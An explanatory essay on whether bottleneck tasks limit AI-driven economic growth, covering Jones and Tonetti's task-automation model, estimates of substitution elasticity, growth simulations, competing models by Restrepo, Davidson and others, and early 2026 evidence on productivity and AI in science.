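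One explanation is that new tasks replaced the automated ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016) that automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages people to create new tasks. Automation and new tasks can then advance together, but if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines take over every task. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the pair's later work, reports that new tasks fully made up for displacement between 1947 and 1987. On this account, machines' share of an up-to-date list of tasks stayed roughly constant.

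Aghion and colleagues' explanation is that machines' share of tasks kept rising while the automated tasks became cheap. Farming is the classic case, since it is highly mechanised and its share of GDP has fallen towards zero. Computers are a newer case. Jones and Tonetti report that payments to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of income in US private business in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. Assuming that tasks are strong complements, they also estimate that the capital share, which was 42% in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero by then if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks.

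Falling prices may not be the whole reason for farming's decline, because people also spend a smaller part of their income on food as they get richer. The evidence on robots is also inconclusive. Aghion and colleagues found little relationship between how many robots US industries adopted from 2004 to 2014 and how their capital shares changed, but market power and the strength of unions also affect those shares.

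A direct record of the share of tasks automated would help decide between the explanations. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They found that about a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950, and that machines have taken over roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year since. At that pace, the share would now be around 80%. But their list of tasks is fixed, so the series covers only old tasks, and Acemoglu and Restrepo could accept it without giving up their explanation.

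The two accounts lead to different readings of a rise in the share of tasks AI can do. If new tasks kept the capital share steady in the past, a sustained rise in AI's share of an up-to-date task list would be a departure from the past, and the capital share would probably rise too. If cheap machines kept it steady, the automated share of tasks has been climbing for a century while growth stayed steady, and a further rise would be unusual only if it were much faster. Both may have contributed. In the σ = 0.5 example, if new tasks held the automated share at 60% instead of 75%, capital per worker would have to reach only 4.5 instead of 18 to keep the capital share at a third.

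## How much the remaining tasks slow growth

Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how much the tasks left to people slow growth, first in US data since 1950 and then in simulations of the future. In their figures for private business, machines' share of tasks rose much faster than capital's share of income:

| Year | Tasks that machines do | Capital share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
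| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

Machines took over more than 70% of the tasks that people still did in 1950, yet labour's share of income fell only from 65% to 58%.

The income figures come from government accounts. The task figures are estimates from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti used instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry. ChatGPT first listed at least 100 essential tasks per industry, all of which people could in principle do and the industry already needed in 1950. It then estimated how automated each task was in various years, and the researchers averaged the estimates with equal weights.

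The researchers call this measurement "heroic", which seems fair, because there can't be much evidence on how far machines had taken over the management of a car factory in 1957. The printed instructions for the car industry even refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, presumably because the researchers reused a prompt about agriculture. They plan to refine the prompts and repeat the exercise many times. Repeating it would show how much the answers vary, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

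### Freezing automation in 1950

To work out what automation contributed, Jones and Tonetti split growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

*TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machines' lead*

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources such as better products. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For private business since 1950, the sum is roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or 1.2% a year. If firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, as the researchers assume, the baseline figure is an upper limit and the figure for machines' lead is a lower limit.

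On this account, firms hand a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so productivity does not jump at the switch. It rises afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring how much new firms add to growth. Apple and Google added very little in their first year, but a great deal if their later contributions are included.

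They therefore measure automation's contribution by the growth that would have been lost if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks. As the capital share fell towards zero, machines' improvement would have added less and less to growth, and at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. But inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would presumably have worked on something else.

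The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumptions | Baseline growth (at most) | Machines' lead (at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6% | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2% | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1% | No figure given |

A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. Automation matters more when σ is higher and tasks are easier to substitute, because Jones and Tonetti credit it with raising workers' effective productivity by the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). With machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, automation adds 1.9% a year at σ = 0.1 and 3.4% at σ = 0.5. The measured total is about 2.3%, so at σ = 0.5 everything else combined must have reduced productivity, which is hard to believe.

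The last row is the most worrying. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, baseline growth could explain nearly all of the 1.2%, and the data would no longer be evidence that automation drove growth. The claim that automation produced most past growth therefore depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates.

### If AI became infinitely good at some tasks

Suppose AI could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and nothing else changed. If those tasks currently have cost share *s*, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that total output is multiplied by:

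*(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))*

For example, labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. That makes *s* one third, so the bracket equals 1.5. At σ = 0.3 the exponent is 0.43, and 1.5 to the power 0.43 is about 1.19, a gain of 19%. The table compares this with software, which makes up about 2% of GDP.

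| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (33% of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The formula uses the tasks' share of costs, so even a large share of tasks may have little effect on output. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines did 81% of tasks in 2023 but accounted for 42% of income. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, output would rise by only 26% at σ = 0.3.

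Charles Jones makes a version of this argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, summarises the essay and reports a gain of 19% if AI replaced half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, but it gives the same gain for a third of inputs if σ is 0.3. A small change in σ can thus offset a large change in how much work AI does.

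These estimated gains are probably too low even if σ is right, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. People who used to do cognitive work could take other jobs. If they all did, and were as good at those jobs as the people already in them, the 19% gain would become about 48%. That assumption is generous because few accountants can do an electrician's work, though some would retrain. The formula also leaves out any inventions that AI might make.

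### The evidence for a low σ

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti based their value of 0.3 on studies of a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They cite a review of many such studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and two other papers with estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. In their model, σ must be lower than these estimates, because firms can replace labour with capital not only by using more of the tasks that machines already do, which depends on σ, but also by giving machines new tasks, which does not.

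The fall in computers' share of income since 2000 is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computing, because if σ were above 1, the huge drop in the price of computing should have raised that share. But it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.75, and the gain from automating cognitive work is more than ten times as large at 0.75. The share also rose in the late 1990s, perhaps because computers were taking over new tasks faster than they were getting cheaper.

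Jones also uses the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that reading scans is only part of the job, and that automating 75% of a worker's tasks can make the rest more valuable. But demand for scans may also have risen for other reasons, and hospitals may have been slow to adopt the software.

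Past estimates could also be a poor guide to AI. They describe economies where each machine did a narrow set of tasks and firms had a few years to adjust. Substitution could become easier if AI lets firms redesign their work to need less of a scarce task.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti's simulations add research to the model. Society spends part of its output on research that improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Both simulations use σ = 0.3 and assume that people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year, a number the researchers chose "via introspection".

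In the slow scenario, machines' lead starts at the 3.6% a year estimated for private business since 1950, then widens as research speeds up. Growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti ran versions in which machines eventually do every task, approach 100% without reaching it, or can never do a small fraction. All three look the same for the next 75 years, but growth eventually explodes in the first version and becomes very slow in the last.

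In the fast scenario, machines throughout the economy at first improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5% a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The difference comes down to a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

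*Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth of total output*

Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1. In the slow scenario, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3%, or just under 1. In the fast scenario, where the automation rate is about 4%, Φ is about 2.

The slow scenario is very close to the dividing line of Φ = 1. With the other inputs unchanged, an automation rate of 1.8% would take Φ slightly above 1, and σ = 0.5 would raise it to 1.3. The model is therefore a weak guide to whether growth will eventually explode. Its forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to these inputs. In a simplified equation from the same paper, income takes *1/((Φ−1) × the initial growth rate)* years to become infinite. With Φ at 1.3 and initial growth of 2%, that is about 170 years.

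The results have changed between versions. In the slow scenario, incomes in 2060 were 19% above trend in Jones's February 2026 slides, 13% in the March paper and 15% in his May slides. In the fast scenario, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in March to 13% in May. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's July blog post about the paper, quoted the 13% figure and gave σ as 0.2. The lower limit on machines' lead across industries fell from 5 percentage points in the February abstract to 3 in March. These changes don't affect the broad result, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

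### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks

According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Much of the argument about Jones and Tonetti's paper is also about how capable AI could affect bottlenecks.

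Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that each new idea in the model improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold up production, because they could earn most there. Baumol's cost disease strengthens this objection, since spending on bottleneck tasks grows as everything else gets cheaper. But a large reward doesn't guarantee quick success. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since DARPA, a US defence research agency, organised a race for them in 2005, even though driving is a very common paid task.

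Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, meaning AI systems that companies can build up through investment, as they do machinery. This could relieve the main drag on growth, the slow improvement of human labour. In one sense, the model already includes digital workers, because a digital worker that does a task is a form of capital. But the speed at which companies can add them and the number of tasks they can take on might change. The objection is then that the historical automation rate is too low for AI, which is a reason to prefer something nearer the fast scenario.

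Coey's point about people and machines working together is harder to fit into the model. Either a machine or a person does each task, so better AI never makes a person better at a task that only people do. If AI helped people in bottleneck jobs, such as nurses or electricians, improve by 3% a year instead of 0.5%, long-run growth in income per person would also rise to about 3% in the version of the model where some tasks always need people. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that he has suggested extensions without building them.

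In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together are stronger than the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

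This does not contradict the 2% gain from infinite software, because the two calculations measure different things. The 2% is what the economy would gain from unlimited amounts of the software it uses now. Davidson and colleagues count the effect of software research on later research, including research on AI itself. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario also ends in an explosion, so the dispute is mostly about speed. The six-year figure assumes that AI does all software research, but at Anthropic in August 2026 Claude did none of the measured research work fully autonomously.

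Pascual Restrepo goes further in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) and assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all useful work, given enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality or the arts, can stay fixed without holding growth back. He shows that if computing power keeps growing, AI ends up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it.

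The argument from comparative advantage, that machines should leave some essential tasks to people, fails here because human labour is limited. If AI did one essential task and people did another, output of the first would keep rising while the second held everything up. At some point it would pay to use computing power for both. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, total output becomes:

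*Y = A × (computing power + the computing power that human work saves)*

Suppose the economy has 900 units of computing power, and people do work that would otherwise take another 100. Doubling the computing power raises the total from 1,000 to 1,900, so output rises by 90%. As computing power grows, human work makes up a smaller share of the total, and output grows at almost the same rate as computing power. Growth can be fast, but it doesn't become infinite. Workers still earn the value of the computing power they save, but their share of total income falls towards zero.

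Restrepo's conclusion depends on AI being able to do physical work too. He assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need, and he treats energy as part of the computing budget. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions whether AI will be able to do all physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. If AI can never do one essential physical task, people keep a share of income no matter how much computing power there is.

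Bara's numerical example assumes σ = 1 and gives physical work half of all income. AI can do physical work, but only with an enormous amount of computing power, so it takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. Between those dates, computing power grows by about 20% a year but output by only about 10%, because the amount and productivity of human labour stay the same. With σ below 1, growth would be much more limited, and it would eventually stop if AI could never do the physical work and people didn't get better at it. The dates can't be used as forecasts, because the example's economy has only about half a million full-time workers and does as much computing in a year as the world's computers could do in about ten seconds, based on Restrepo's estimate of their capacity.

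Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. On that view, σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering because the remaining bottlenecks will be resources such as energy. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some physical and social tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is rapid progress on cognitive tests and some early results in robot dexterity. This evidence is a reason to doubt a forecast based only on past automation, but it only weakly supports the claim that robots will be cheap and reliable enough to do such jobs within four years.

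### Evidence from 2026

The latest figures don't show how strong the bottlenecks are. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. AI had improved greatly by then, so growth this low could reflect bottlenecks, but it could also reflect slow adoption. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* points out that earlier technologies showed up in economic data only years or decades later, once companies had changed how they worked.

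Suppose AI has raised total output by 10%. Every company might already use it, with bottlenecks limiting the gain to 10%. Or companies that produce a fifth of output might use it and gain 50%, while the others gain nothing. Wider adoption would add nothing in the first case and another 40 percentage points in the second. Economists can't distinguish these cases from the national figure alone, which also reflects investment, the mix of industries and the business cycle.

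*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) gives a more direct hint, from a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Nearly half used AI every day, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing hold up the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They expect people's capacity to check AI's output to become the main limit on growth.

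Still, a longer backlog doesn't mean slower science. If AI suggests more hypotheses and laboratories test the best ones first, discoveries could speed up while the backlog grows. Funding cuts or a shortage of technicians could also lengthen the backlog, and laboratories may have adopted chatbots but not yet automated their experiments. The survey relies on scientists' own accounts of their backlogs and has no comparison group working without AI.

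In November 2026, METR calculated from data published by OpenAI that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should have slowed instead. If AI caused the speedup by doing more of the research, bottlenecks may be weak, at least in AI research. But more computing power, better data or a few good ideas from human researchers could also have contributed. Even if AI caused all of it, the figure covers one stage of work at one company, and a model that predicts text better still has to be turned into a useful product.

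Benjamin Jones (2025) shows why research speed alone can't tell us how much bottlenecks matter. The effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A modest speed-up could mean that AI does few tasks, does many badly, or does many well while something else holds up the work. A better test would be to choose laboratories that already use AI wherever it works and give some of them much more AI for the same tasks. If their output barely rose, the cause would probably be the tasks that AI doesn't do.
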